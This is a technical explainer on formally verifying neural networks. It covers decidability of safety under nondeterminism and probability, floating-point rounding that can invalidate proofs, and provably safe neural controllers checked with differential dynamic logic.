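Suppose that some deployed system did have the control flow aⁿbaⁿ. The propositional theorem would still tell its developer very little, because the letters leave out what each step computes. Take the safety property of N, and put letters for its assignments and a letter p for the condition 0 ≤ y ≤ 1:

```
[ ((q? ; a) ∪ ((not q)? ; b)) ; ((r? ; c) ∪ ((not r)? ; d)) ; e ] p
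```

The decision procedure will correctly report that this formula is not valid, since e could be a step that makes p false. It would give the same result for every other network with two ReLUs and the same layout, whatever the weights. Propositional dynamic logic is decidable partly because it does not represent any of the differences that make one network safe and another unsafe. Since its decidability does not help verify N, losing decidability would not make N harder to verify.

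The theorem also depends on being free to choose the system in which a formula is true. If the system is a given finite diagram of states and steps, even [aⁿbaⁿ]φ is easy to check:

1. List every pair of states (s, t) with a b-step from s to t.
2. For each pair (s, t) on the list, find every state s′ with an a-step to s and every state t′ that an a-step reaches from t. Add each pair (s′, t′).
3. Repeat until no new pairs appear. With k states there are at most k² pairs, so this must happen.
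4. The list now contains exactly the pairs that aⁿbaⁿ connects. Check whether φ is true at the second state of each pair that begins with the current state.

A fixed-precision network that interacts with a finite environment has a diagram of this kind, although the diagram is usually far too large to write down.

In first-order dynamic logic, reasoning about regular programs is already as hard as reasoning about non-regular ones. Partial correctness is Π⁰₂-complete both for while programs and for the most general programs, and the full logic is Π¹₁-complete even when it allows only regular programs. The recurrent networks that run two-counter machines also have regular control flow, but no algorithm can decide safety for all of them.

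The propositional results are more relevant to claims about the order of steps, such as "the agent always asks for approval before it sends an email". A proof of such a claim can treat the network as a letter whose effects are unrestricted, if the surrounding software enforces the order. If that software calls itself recursively, it matters whether its calls and returns are distinct, visible steps.

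### The inputs that a network accepts

A formal language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. A network that accepts or rejects each string it reads also defines a language, the set of strings it accepts. A recurrent network with fixed precision has finitely many states, so its language is regular.

Suppose a recurrent network adds 1 to a stored number h for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. It accepts if no a came after a b, h never fell below 0, and h is 0 at the end. If h can grow without limit, the network accepts exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ, which do not form a regular language. If h has 8 bits and stops at 255, the network accepts 300 a's followed by 255 b's, and its language is regular. The program is the same while loop in both cases, so regular control flow does not imply a regular language.

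Training can produce such counters. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav trained two kinds of recurrent network on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ. The LSTM, which can keep adding to a stored number, learned to count and handled strings longer than those it was trained on. The GRU, which keeps its stored numbers between −1 and 1, did worse on longer strings.

The languages a transformer can accept depend on its type of attention as well as its precision. Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin proved in 2024 that a transformer accepts only star-free languages if each position attends to exactly one earlier position and has no other information about where it is. Star-free languages are a subclass of the regular languages that excludes, for example, the set of strings with an even number of a's. The softmax transformers that Sälzer and colleagues studied can accept the set of texts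 whose token counts satisfy x² + y² = z², which no pushdown automaton can recognise.

Safety can be undecidable for a class of networks even if every network in it accepts a regular language. A recurrent network that runs a two-counter machine accepts either no sequence or every sequence of at least a certain length, depending on whether the machine halts. Both languages are regular and have simple automata, but no algorithm can always tell which of the two a given network accepts. Conversely, an algorithm can decide whether a pushdown automaton accepts any string, even though its language may not be regular. Verification requires the automaton itself, which a verifier can construct from the weights of a fixed-precision recurrent network but not from those of every network that uses exact arithmetic.

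### Weights that nobody can read

Trained networks are irregular in the informal sense. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes them as black boxes in which small changes can have significant effects, but adds that they still follow "a precise sequence of instructions" and are in principle open to formal verification.

A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it works, and the invariant is often that reason written down. Training adjusts numbers to reduce an error and leaves no such reason behind. Even the small network f is harder to recognise in the form

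```
f(x)  =  0.4·ReLU(2.5x)  −  1.25·ReLU(0.8x − 0.8)
```

The ramp from 0 to 1 is no longer obvious from the weights, but the function is the same, and the same three cases prove that its output stays in that range. The algorithm that decides statements of linear real arithmetic works on every ReLU network, whether or not its weights are readable. Unreadable weights can make a proof harder to find, but every true safety property of a ReLU network has a proof if linear real arithmetic can express it.

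Some proofs require almost no knowledge of the network's internals. Those for the loop B and the simulated car each relied on a single fact about the network. Opacity is a bigger obstacle when a network is too large for any solver, because people then have to supply intermediate facts, such as what a certain layer computes. For a large language model, they can seldom state such facts precisely enough for a proof.

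*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes to avoid the problem by using networks only to learn. Developers would extract the algorithm that a network has learned, perhaps with help from a second AI system that has full access to the network, and run it as ordinary code that they can verify. The paper argues that the power of networks comes from their ability to learn, not to execute, so the extracted code need not perform worse.

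An advantage of the plan is that the certificate would cover the code that runs, so an error in the extraction could make the system less capable but could not invalidate the proof. But the plan assumes that what the network learned has a description short and orderly enough to verify. N is already a program for f, and a program made by copying out a billion weights would be no easier to verify than the network. For large language models, nobody has yet shown that a much simpler program could do the same work.

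## How nondeterminism changes the limits

The proofs for the network f and the loop B cover every input, but they assume that the input determines everything that happens afterwards, which is often untrue in deployed systems. Chatbots usually pick each token at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. A controller's next reading depends on things its program does not determine, such as wind or traffic. When several agents or processor threads run side by side, a scheduler chooses which acts next. Even a single pass through a feed-forward network can give slightly different numbers for the same input, because a parallel chip may add the same terms in a different order.

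In theory, nondeterminism makes claims about halting much harder to prove, but not claims about safety. In practice, the order in which the code adds numbers can also change how the result is rounded, so a property proved for a network over the real numbers can fail to hold for the code that runs.

### Unknown choices and probabilities

The most permissive form of nondeterminism in dynamic logic is wildcard assignment, x := ?, which gives x an arbitrary value from the domain. Harel and colleagues note that it is often called "random assignment" in the literature, although it does not involve probability. It can model a sensor reading or a user's message, where a developer may know which values can occur but not how often. The formula [x := ?]φ is equivalent to "for all x, φ". Unlike a quantifier, a wildcard assignment can appear inside a loop and assign a new value on each iteration.

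Treating nondeterminism as unknown choice or as probability can lead to opposite conclusions about the same program. For example, suppose a program flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the flips are treated as unknown choices, tails forever is a possible run, so the program does not always halt. If they are treated as random, the chance of n tails in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1.

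The softmax that turns a language model's scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability, unless a very small one rounds to 0. If the software samples from all the tokens, every text up to the length limit is a possible output. The property "no run produces this text" is then false for every such model, even if the text would almost never appear. A developer can block certain outputs in the software or try to prove a limit on their probability. Such a limit has to account for the amount of use. If each answer independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing harm, a billion answers have about a 63% chance of including at least one harmful one.

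### Safety keeps its level

A run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, so it has made only finitely many choices by then. If each choice is an integer, a single number w can encode them all. "No sequence of choices reaches a bad state" therefore means that for every input x, every w and every t, the program started on x and following the choices in w is not in a bad state at step t. All the quantifiers in this statement are "for all", so the question remains Π⁰₁ over the integers, even if each choice has infinitely many options.

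We can make a nondeterministic program deterministic by supplying its choices, w, as a second input, and the new program is safe exactly when the original is. Nondeterminism doesn't make uninterpreted partial correctness harder either, because it is already Π⁰₂-complete for deterministic while programs.

Invariants work as before too. Suppose that the surroundings, instead of the stored number s, supply the network's input in each round:

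```
C  =  x := ? ; N ; s := (s + y)/2
```

The invariant is again 0 ≤ s ≤ 1. The wildcard assignment becomes "for every x", and the earlier proof of [N](0 ≤ y ≤ 1) already covers every real x. So every round of C preserves the invariant, and C* is safe whatever values arrive. The proof is as short as the one for B, although each round now has infinitely many possible outcomes. Testing would be much harder, because ten rounds with only 100 possible readings each allow 10²⁰ different sequences.

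### Some run or every run

When a program can make nondeterministic choices, ⟨α⟩φ is weaker than total correctness, because one good run is enough to make it true. For example, ⟨y := 1 ∪ y := 2⟩(y = 1) is true even though the program can also set y to 2. If a coding agent samples its actions, ⟨agent⟩(all tests pass) is true as long as some possible sequence of samples, however unlikely, makes all the tests pass.

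Total correctness requires every run to halt and every final state to satisfy φ. The second part is [α]φ. For the first, Harel and colleagues describe an additional formula, "halt α", which they build up from the parts of the program:

- A basic step or a test always halts.
- α ; β halts if α halts and, after every run of α, β halts.
- α ∪ β halts if both α and β do.
- α* halts if no infinite sequence of rounds is possible and α itself halts in every round that can occur.

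Propositional dynamic logic cannot express total correctness on its own. Adding a halt predicate lets it do so, as "halt α and [α]φ", and validity remains decidable in exponential time.

The operators [α] and ⟨α⟩ cannot express whether a program must halt, because they depend only on which final states it can reach from which starting states. Over the whole numbers, "x := ?" and "x := 0 ; (x := x + 1)*" can reach exactly the same final states, so no formula without "halt" distinguishes them. But the first program halts after one step, whereas the second might count forever if the choice to continue is made after each round.

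### Halting when the options are finite

Suppose a program has finitely many options at each step. Its possible runs from one input form a tree, with the starting state at the root and a branch for each option. A procedure can confirm that every run halts by extending all unfinished runs one step at a time and stopping when none are left.

König's lemma guarantees that the procedure finishes whenever every run halts. By the lemma, an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many branches contains an infinite path. At least one of the root's branches must lead to infinitely many nodes. The same is true of the next node on that branch, and so on, so following these branches traces an infinite path. If every run halts, the tree of runs has no infinite path, so it must be finite.

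Halting on every run from a given input is therefore semi-decidable, as halting is for deterministic programs. The lemma also implies that if every run from an input halts, they all halt within some fixed number of steps.

### Halting when the options are infinite

Over the whole numbers, the program

```
x := ? ; while x > 0 do x := x − 1
```

halts in every run, but no number of steps is enough for all its runs. Its tree has infinitely many branches at the root, so the procedure cannot finish even the first level.

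For programs with such choices, "every run halts" is Π¹₁-complete. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, credit this result to Chandra (1978) and to Apt and Plotkin (1986). The question is no harder than Π¹₁ because it has the form "for every infinite sequence of choices, there exists a t such that the program has halted by step t". To see that it is this hard, take a tree whose nodes are finite lists of whole numbers, with an algorithm that tests whether a given list belongs to the tree. Let a program start with the empty list and run

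```
while list is in the tree do (x := ? ; add x to the end of list)
```

A run continues forever exactly when it follows an infinite path through the tree, so every run halts exactly when the tree has no infinite path. Deciding whether such a tree has an infinite path is a standard example of a problem at this level.

Nondeterminism moves halting to a much higher level of undecidability but leaves safety at the same level. A safety violation shows up after finitely many choices, which one number can encode, whereas a failure to halt needs an infinite sequence of choices, which no single number can encode.

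Real sensors and message boxes accept only finitely many values, so one might dismiss infinite choice as an idealisation. But a common assumption about parallel programs brings it back. Suppose that one thread keeps adding 1 to x until another lowers a flag:

```
x := 0 ; up := 1 ; while up = 1 do (x := x + 1  ∪  up := 0)
```

The program may never halt if the scheduler can ignore the second thread forever. Engineers usually assume that the scheduler is fair, meaning that every waiting thread eventually runs. Every fair run of this program halts, and x can end up as any whole number. Fairness with two options per step therefore has the same effect as x := ?, so deciding whether every fair run halts is as hard as deciding whether a program with infinite choice always halts.

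Developers can often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. "Every run halts within a million steps" is a safety property, where a bad state is one whose step counter has passed a million. If each step has finitely many options, an algorithm can decide this property for a single input by building the tree of possible runs down to that depth.

### The chance of harm

*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) studies programs that flip coins but have no other source of nondeterminism. Its results can be used to classify how hard it is to decide whether the chance of harm is at most p, where p is a fraction such as 1/1,000.

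Assume that the coins are fair and that each step uses at most one flip. An algorithm can then go through all 2ⁿ sequences of n flips and compute the share h(n) that lead to harm within n steps. As n grows, h(n) never falls, and it approaches the true chance of harm. The chance exceeds p exactly when h(n) > p for some n, and a search will eventually find such an n if one exists. "The chance of harm is at most p" therefore means that h(n) ≤ p for all n. This is a Π⁰₁ statement, and it remains one if we add "for every input".

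Deciding whether the chance of harm is at most 1/2 is also as hard as any Π⁰₁ question. The proof slightly modifies a construction by Kaminski and Katoen. A program flips a fair coin and does harm at once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the program runs some machine M and does harm only if M halts. The chance of harm is 1 if M halts and 1/2 if it doesn't, so an algorithm that could always tell whether the chance is at most 1/2 would solve the halting problem.

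Requiring the chance of harm to be less than p, instead of at most p, raises the problem's level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Checking that h(n) < p for all n is not enough, because h(n) may climb towards p without ever reaching it. For example, if a program flips a coin until it lands heads and then does harm, h(n) is always below 1, but the chance of harm is 1. The correct condition is that there exists a gap δ > 0 such that h(n) ≤ p − δ for all n, which puts "there exists" in front of "for all". Kaminski and Katoen prove that strict upper limits on a program's expected outcome are Σ⁰₂-complete, which is the level with that order of quantifiers. Someone who wants to guarantee a chance of less than one in a million can instead try to prove that it is at most one in two million.

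These results treat the flips as truly random and independent. Software normally uses a generator that computes "random" numbers from a starting value, so a proof about probabilities also depends on the generator's quality.

### Halting with coins

A program halts almost surely if it halts with probability 1. According to Kaminski and Katoen, deciding this is Π⁰₂-complete even for a single input. The problem is in Π⁰₂ because a program halts almost surely exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is an n such that the program halts within n steps with probability above 1 − ε.

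Deciding whether a program that flips coins halts with probability 1 is hard because the program can use the flips to choose an input. Suppose it flips a coin until it gets heads, counts the tails, and runs an ordinary program Q on that count. The count equals any given whole number i with probability 1/2^(i+1), so the combined program halts with probability 1 exactly when Q halts on every whole number. Deciding whether a program with coin flips halts with probability 1 on one input is therefore as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on all inputs. Deciding it for all inputs to the program with coin flips is no harder than for one.

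A program that halts almost surely can still have an infinite expected running time. For example, a walker who starts one step from home and moves a step left or right with equal chance gets home with probability 1, but the expected number of steps is infinite. Deciding whether the expected time is finite is Σ⁰₂-complete for one input and Π⁰₃-complete, one level higher, for all inputs. Kaminski and Katoen find the first result counterintuitive because it means an algorithm can turn any program that fails to halt on some input into one with a finite expected running time.

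The construction turns a program Q into a new program that simulates Q on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. After each step of the simulation, the new program flips a fair coin to decide whether to stop altogether. Whenever Q halts on an input, the new program idles for 2ᵏ steps, where k is the number of flips so far. It has a 1/2ᵏ chance of getting that far, so each idle period adds 1 to the expected running time. If Q halts on every input, there are infinitely many of these additions and the expected time is infinite. If Q runs forever on some input, there are only finitely many, and the expected time is finite because the coin flips also keep the expected length of the simulation finite.

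*On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2019) covers these termination questions and others, such as whether the covariance of two variables equals a given constant.

### Coins and choices together

A chatbot involves both randomness and nondeterminism when it samples its answers and an unknown user chooses the messages. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana study programs that allow both coin flips and choices between two options. They require results to hold for every scheduler, meaning any rule that makes the choices based on what has happened so far. Under this requirement, deciding whether a program halts almost surely remains Π⁰₂-complete, but deciding whether its expected running time is finite becomes Π¹₁-complete.

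A simple program shows what nondeterminism changes. It starts with s = 1, and a scheduler chooses whether to continue or move on. If the scheduler continues, the program flips a coin. Heads multiplies s by 4 and returns to the choice, while tails ends the program. If the scheduler moves on, the program idles for s steps and halts.

If the scheduler continues n times and then stops, the program survives with probability 1/2ⁿ and then idles for 4ⁿ steps, which adds 2ⁿ to the expected time. If the scheduler continues forever, the coin ends the program after two flips on average. The expected time is therefore finite under every scheduler, but no single bound holds for all of them. The scheduler can also choose any whole number n this way, and the coin prevents it from putting off the choice forever. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana use this to simulate a choice among infinitely many options with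 only two options and a coin, which leads to the Π¹₁ result.

It also defeats a common method of proof, which assigns each state a real number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step. The starting state's number would have to exceed a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ for every n, which no real number does. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's proof rule therefore uses transfinite ordinals, which continue the counting sequence beyond all the whole numbers. If a developer asks for a single bound on the expected time that holds for all schedulers, the question returns to the lower level Σ⁰₂. This guarantee is also more useful for most purposes.

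The claim that the chance of harm is at most p under every scheduler is still Π⁰₁. If some scheduler makes the chance of harm exceed p, the chance already exceeds p after some finite number of steps. Only finitely many sequences of coin flips can occur in those steps, so a finite table of the scheduler's choices is enough to demonstrate the violation, and a search through all such tables will find one.

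In the table, halting means halting in every run, or with probability 1 if there are random choices. Safety means that no run reaches a bad state, or that the probability of reaching one is at most p.

| What leaves the next step open | Safety, every input | Halting, one input | Halting, every input | Finite expected time, one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Π⁰₁ | Σ⁰₁ | Π⁰₂ | Same as halting |
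| Finitely many options | Π⁰₁ | Σ⁰₁ | Π⁰₂ | Same as halting |
| Any whole number | Π⁰₁ | Π¹₁ | Π¹₁ | Same as halting |
| Fair coins | Π⁰₁ | Π⁰₂ | Π⁰₂ | Σ⁰₂ |
| Fair coins and two options | Π⁰₁ | Π⁰₂ | Π⁰₂ | Π¹₁ |

### The order of a sum

Computers usually store a network's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. In the 64-bit format, known as double precision, the available numbers near 10¹⁶ lie 2 apart. The result of a sum can therefore depend on how the terms are grouped:

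```
(10^16 − 10^16) + 1    =   0 + 1            =   1
10^16 + (−10^16 + 1)   =   10^16 − 10^16    =   0
```

In the second line, −10¹⁶ + 1 falls halfway between two available numbers and rounds to −10¹⁶, so the 1 disappears.

A node in a large network may add thousands of terms. A parallel chip splits such a sum into parts, and the split can vary with the chip model, the software version and the number of requests the chip processes together. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on that choice, so a chatbot that always picks the highest-scoring token can still give different answers to the same prompt.

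A finite sum can be computed in only finitely many orders, so nondeterminism in the order of summation doesn't make any decidable question undecidable. But it leaves unclear which object a proof is about.

### Proofs over the reals and the code that runs

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) provably satisfies 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 for every real x, but the bound can fail when a computer runs f. In the 32-bit format that common machine-learning libraries use by default, the available numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. If x = 16,777,218, then x − 1 falls halfway between two available numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 16,777,216. The program therefore returns 16,777,218 − 16,777,216 = 2.

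If x is at most 16,777,216, the property also holds in 32-bit arithmetic, because x − 1 is exact whenever x is 1 or more. Loop B therefore stays safe, since it never gives the network an input above 2. Loop C accepts every x, so it is no longer safe. If s = 1 and the input is 16,777,218, the next value of s is 1.5.

Rounding the weights for storage can break the property even if all later arithmetic is exact. The less readable version of f was 0.4·ReLU(2.5x) − 1.25·ReLU(0.8x − 0.8). The 32-bit format cannot store 0.8 exactly and uses a number about 0.00000001 larger. With the stored weights and exact arithmetic, the output is about 1.000000015 for every x above 1. A certificate must therefore specify whether it covers the weights as written or as stored.

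*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the sigmoid. Over the reals, a larger input never gives a smaller output. But in 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999.

An error of this size is harmless in most uses. But Manino and colleagues, citing earlier studies, write that rounding differences in networks are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce over the reals. An attacker who understands the rounding can look for inputs where the code behaves differently from what was proved. If a network's proved limit is well inside the safe range, a small error will not take it outside, but it could if the solver only just ruled out a violation.

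### Verifying the code itself

The obvious response is to verify the program that runs, with its actual number format and order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested how well existing tools do this. They collected 912 pieces of C code, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each, in some cases because they had built the network to have or lack the property, and in others because they had tried every input. (A function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs.)

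Eight general-purpose software verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the examples on average and wrong ones on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Part of the difficulty is that functions such as tanh come from mathematical libraries, which round differently from one another. But when Manino and colleagues supplied the verifiers with explicit code for these functions, the results hardly improved.

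The specialised tool that won the 2025 network contest settled about 95% of its main-track problems. The two figures come from different sets of problems, so they don't measure precisely how much difficulty rounding adds. Still, tools that reason about the exact code cannot yet handle large networks, which are mostly checked by tools that reason about idealised arithmetic. However, Manino and colleagues report that most of the software verifiers improved greatly on neural network code between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of their collection appeared.

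Even a perfect software verifier would need access to the code that runs the network. The standard formats for exchanging networks describe the layers but omit many details of how a program carries out the arithmetic. A certificate for one implementation may therefore not apply after a software update.

### Proving every order safe

A stronger certificate would cover every order in which the chip might add the terms. Checking the orders one by one is hopeless, since ten numbers already allow more than 34 million ways to group them. A standard result of numerical analysis covers them all at once. For n terms t₁, …, tₙ and any order of addition,

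```
|computed sum − exact sum|  ≤  (n − 1) · u · (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|)
```

provided that no number becomes too large for the format. Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format.

Wildcard assignment can express this as a program over the reals. If E is a limit on the right-hand side for all permitted inputs, replace each sum by

```
v := t₁ + … + tₙ ; e := ? ; (−E ≤ e ≤ E)? ; v := v + e
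```

and treat the rounding of products in the same way. If the new program is safe, so is the network under every order of addition. For a ReLU network, the extra conditions are linear, so they fit the methods that existing solvers use, although the solver's own arithmetic needs the same care.

The error limit E grows with the square of the number of terms. It is about 0.06 for 1,000 terms of size at most 1, and about 6 for 10,000 such terms. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but the proof has to allow for the worst case, and the allowances add up from layer to layer, so many safe networks will fail the test. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips, u is 65,536 times larger, which makes the limit useless for long sums unless the chip keeps its running totals in a more precise format.

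A developer can instead make the software add numbers in one fixed order. This removes the nondeterminism, so the proof only has to cover that order, but the program may run more slowly and the certificate doesn't apply to any other order.

For some properties, neither method is necessary. For example, a last step that replaces y with min(1, max(0, y)) still keeps the output between 0 and 1, because comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding. The only exception is NaN, the value that floating-point formats use for undefined results such as 0/0, which the program has to catch before it compares anything.

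## Proving a neural controller safe for unbounded time

A network that steers a physical machine is the most direct test case for the dispute. The network reads the machine's state and outputs an action, then repeats this after the machine moves, for a number of rounds that nobody knows in advance. The proof for the simulated car in a crosswind covered any number of rounds, but only for that one car. No algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind, even if the physics is trivial and the network is small.

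### Why no algorithm can verify every control loop

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, study loops in which a ReLU network N takes the state x of a plant as input and outputs a control signal u. The plant then moves to a new state P(x, u). They prove that it is undecidable whether such a loop, started somewhere in a given set of states, ever reaches a given target set, such as the unsafe states. This holds even when the plant's new state is just the control signal, so that P(x, u) = u.

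In the proof, each round of the loop carries out one step of a two-counter machine. The earlier construction for recurrent networks stored a count n as 2⁻ⁿ, but here the state is simply three whole numbers: the line of the next instruction and the two counters, c₀ and c₁. The network has one block per instruction. All the blocks run in every round, but only the one whose line is next changes anything. A block for line 3 can recognise its turn by computing

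```
m  =  ReLU(1 − ReLU(line − 3) − ReLU(3 − line))
```

which is 1 on line 3 and 0 on every other line. If the instruction adds one to the first counter, the block adds m to c₀ and to the line number. Suppose instead that the instruction is "if c₀ is 0, go to line 7, otherwise go to the next line". Then ReLU(m − c₀) is 1 exactly when line 3 is next and c₀ is 0, so the block can compute

```
new line  =  line + m + 3·ReLU(m − c₀)
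```

This gives line 7 from the state (3, 0, 5) and line 4 from (3, 2, 5). Schilling and Zimmermann connect their blocks differently but get the same result. The loop reaches the machine's last line exactly when the machine halts.

The network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop has only one starting state. One hidden layer is also enough if the network can have more inputs and outputs, but this shallow network takes seven rounds to compute what the deep one computes in one.

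Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that the problem is also undecidable for decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple questions such as "is x at most 5?". Engineers like these controllers because people can read them. Unreadable weights are therefore not the cause of the difficulty. With a fixed time limit, the problem for decision trees is PSPACE-complete, and so decidable.

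A search can still detect unsafe networks for many plants. Schilling and Zimmermann consider plants that a finite automaton can describe by reading numbers in binary, including plants that switch between several linear rules. For these, an algorithm can check whether any starting state reaches the unsafe target in exactly k rounds. Repeating the check for k = 0, 1, 2, ... eventually finds a violation if there is one, but can never confirm that a system is safe. Many practical tools check a loop only up to a fixed time, often a few seconds, which is too short to guarantee safety for a whole car journey.

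### Programs that contain physics

A real plant keeps moving between the controller's decisions. Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, therefore adds one kind of step to regular programs. The step "x′ = θ & χ" lets x change at the rate θ for any length of time, as long as χ stays true. For example, a car that is d metres from a line and brakes at 5 metres per second squared follows

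```
d′ = −v,  v′ = −5  &  v ≥ 0
```

where v is its speed. Since the step may end at any moment, a formula [α]φ about it requires φ to hold at every moment of the motion.

*The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2012) gives axioms for such programs. If the solution of a differential equation can be written down, one axiom replaces the equation with that solution at every time t ≥ 0. Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, so proofs about them need invariants too. The equations x′ = y, y′ = −x, which move a point around a circle, have the invariant x² + y² ≤ 1. The quantity x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2yx = 0, so a point that starts at most 1 from the centre stays within that distance. In the simplest step-by-step simulation, however, each step of length h multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h², so the simulated point spirals outwards however small h is.

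No proof system with finite proofs and listable axioms proves every valid formula of this logic, because both loops and differential equations can define the whole numbers. A differential equation can do so by producing a sine wave, whose zeros are evenly spaced. Floyd–Hoare logic becomes relatively complete when the true facts about the data are taken as axioms. That is not enough here, because the data are real numbers and Tarski's algorithm already decides the first-order facts about them. Platzer proves completeness relative to the true facts about differential equations, and also relative to the true facts about programs without differential equations, using simulations with ever smaller steps. Proving properties of software that controls a machine is therefore no harder, in this sense, than proving properties of software alone or motion alone.

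Abou El Wafa and Platzer's *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) describes a class of claims that can be proved without such assumed facts. These claims state that some run reaches a target, and they use strict inequalities such as x > 0, which stay true if x changes very slightly. Every true claim in the class has a finite proof, even if the number of rounds has no preset limit. This could help prove that a controller can fail. Safety claims about a loop fall outside the class because they state that every run avoids the bad states.

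### From permitted actions to a test of the network

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer use this logic to prove networks safe without a time limit. Their method, VerSAILLE, has four steps:

1. Write a control envelope, which is a nondeterministic program that permits a range of safe actions in each state and leaves the choice between them open.
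2. Prove that the loop (envelope ; plant)* never reaches a bad state. A person does this with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, or takes the proof from earlier work. The proof rests on an invariant I.
3. Translate the envelope into a formula M(x, u) that is true only if the envelope permits action u in state x. A method called ModelPlex does this automatically.
4. Ask a network verifier for a state x in which I is true but M(x, N(x)) is false.

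If the network takes only permitted actions wherever I is true, then I is also an invariant of the loop (N ; plant)*, so the loop is safe. The verifier only has to analyze a single forward pass.

The fourth step is decidable for ReLU networks if I and M are statements of real arithmetic. All the undecidability is in the first two steps, finding an envelope and an invariant. An algorithm that could find a suitable pair for every safe system could be used to confirm that every such system is safe, which Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem rules out.

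### Braking before a line

Suppose that a car is d metres from a line it must not cross and is moving at v metres per second, where v is at most 30. Once a second, a network chooses an acceleration a between −5, which is full braking, and 0, which is coasting. Full braking from speed v takes v²/10 metres, so the natural invariant is that the car can still stop in time:

```
I:   0 ≤ v ≤ 30   and   d ≥ v²/10
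```

The envelope permits an action if I will still be true one second later. By then the distance will be d − v − a/2 and the speed v + a, so the condition is

```
M:   d − v − a/2  ≥  (v + a)²/10
```

If the car stops within the second, it only has to stop before the line. The car never moves backwards, so if it is short of the line at the end of the second, it was short of it throughout.

At d = 50 and v = 20, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so I is true. Coasting for a second would leave only 30 metres when the car still needs 40, so M forbids it. Braking at 3 m/s² for a second would leave 31.5 metres and slow the car to 17 m/s. It could then stop in 28.9 metres, so M permits this.

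The small network f from the earlier sections can drive this car. Let the controller be

```
a  =  5·f(d − 4v) − 5
```

which has two ReLUs. Does its output satisfy M in every state where I is true? There are two cases.

- If d ≤ 4v, then f is 0 and the car brakes fully. Its stopping distance falls by exactly as much as it travels, so I stays true.
- If d > 4v, the output lies between −5 and 0. Since v is at most 30, v²/10 is at most 3v, so d is more than v + v²/10. Even coasting for a second would leave more than v²/10 metres. Any braking leaves more distance and requires less.

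The car therefore never crosses the line, however long it drives. From d = 100 and v = 20, it stops after eight seconds, 15 metres short of the line. It alternates between coasting and full braking on the way, which would be uncomfortable but doesn't violate the safety property.

If we replace 4v with 2v, the new network coasts at d = 45 and v = 20. One second later the car has 25 metres left and needs 40 to stop, so it will cross the line even if it brakes fully. A verifier can find this fault from one forward pass, without simulating the crash. For other systems a counterexample may be less serious, because the envelope may forbid some harmless actions or I may be true in states that the system never enters.

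### Conditions that are not linear

The formula M contains squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The proof above dealt with this by replacing v²/10 with the larger quantity 3v. Teuber and colleagues automate this idea in a procedure called Mosaic. It adds linear approximations of each nonlinear condition, divides the input space into non-overlapping regions, and gives an ordinary verifier one linear problem per region.

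An approximation can produce false alarms, so when the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding piece of the input space on which the network is a single affine function. An exact solver then checks the original condition on that piece. The solver's problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of the number of neurons. The procedure is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks.

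The division into regions also affects how much computation is needed. Multiplying out the "and"s and "or"s in one of the aircraft problems below would give as many as 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions. Mosaic reduced it to about 19,000 subproblems.

### Cruise control and an airship

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V and tested it on three systems, using a laptop processor. The first was cruise control, in which a car follows another moving at constant speed. The invariant has the same form as the one for the stop line. They trained one network with two layers of 64 ReLUs and another with four, and analysed both for every distance from 0 to 100 and every relative speed from −200 to 200. With approximation on, each analysis took between 47 seconds and five minutes.

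The larger network chose a forbidden action on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these choices led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues then trained it further, starting about 13% of the practice runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the only remaining unsafe states had a distance of at most 0.08 and a relative speed between −2 and 0.1. An emergency brake could take over in those states, so the network and brake together would be safe on a trip of any length.

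They compared N³V with four tools that follow a control loop for a limited time. On 0.009% of the states, only one of these tools proved anything. It took 711 seconds to prove that the system was safe for 0.1 seconds, whereas N³V needed 124 seconds for the retrained network. The comparison favors N³V somewhat, because a person had already done the reasoning about motion, while the other tools have to compute the motion themselves. But six general-purpose solvers received the same finished condition as N³V, and none of them proved it. Three ran for 12 hours without an answer, two returned "unknown" and one ran out of memory.

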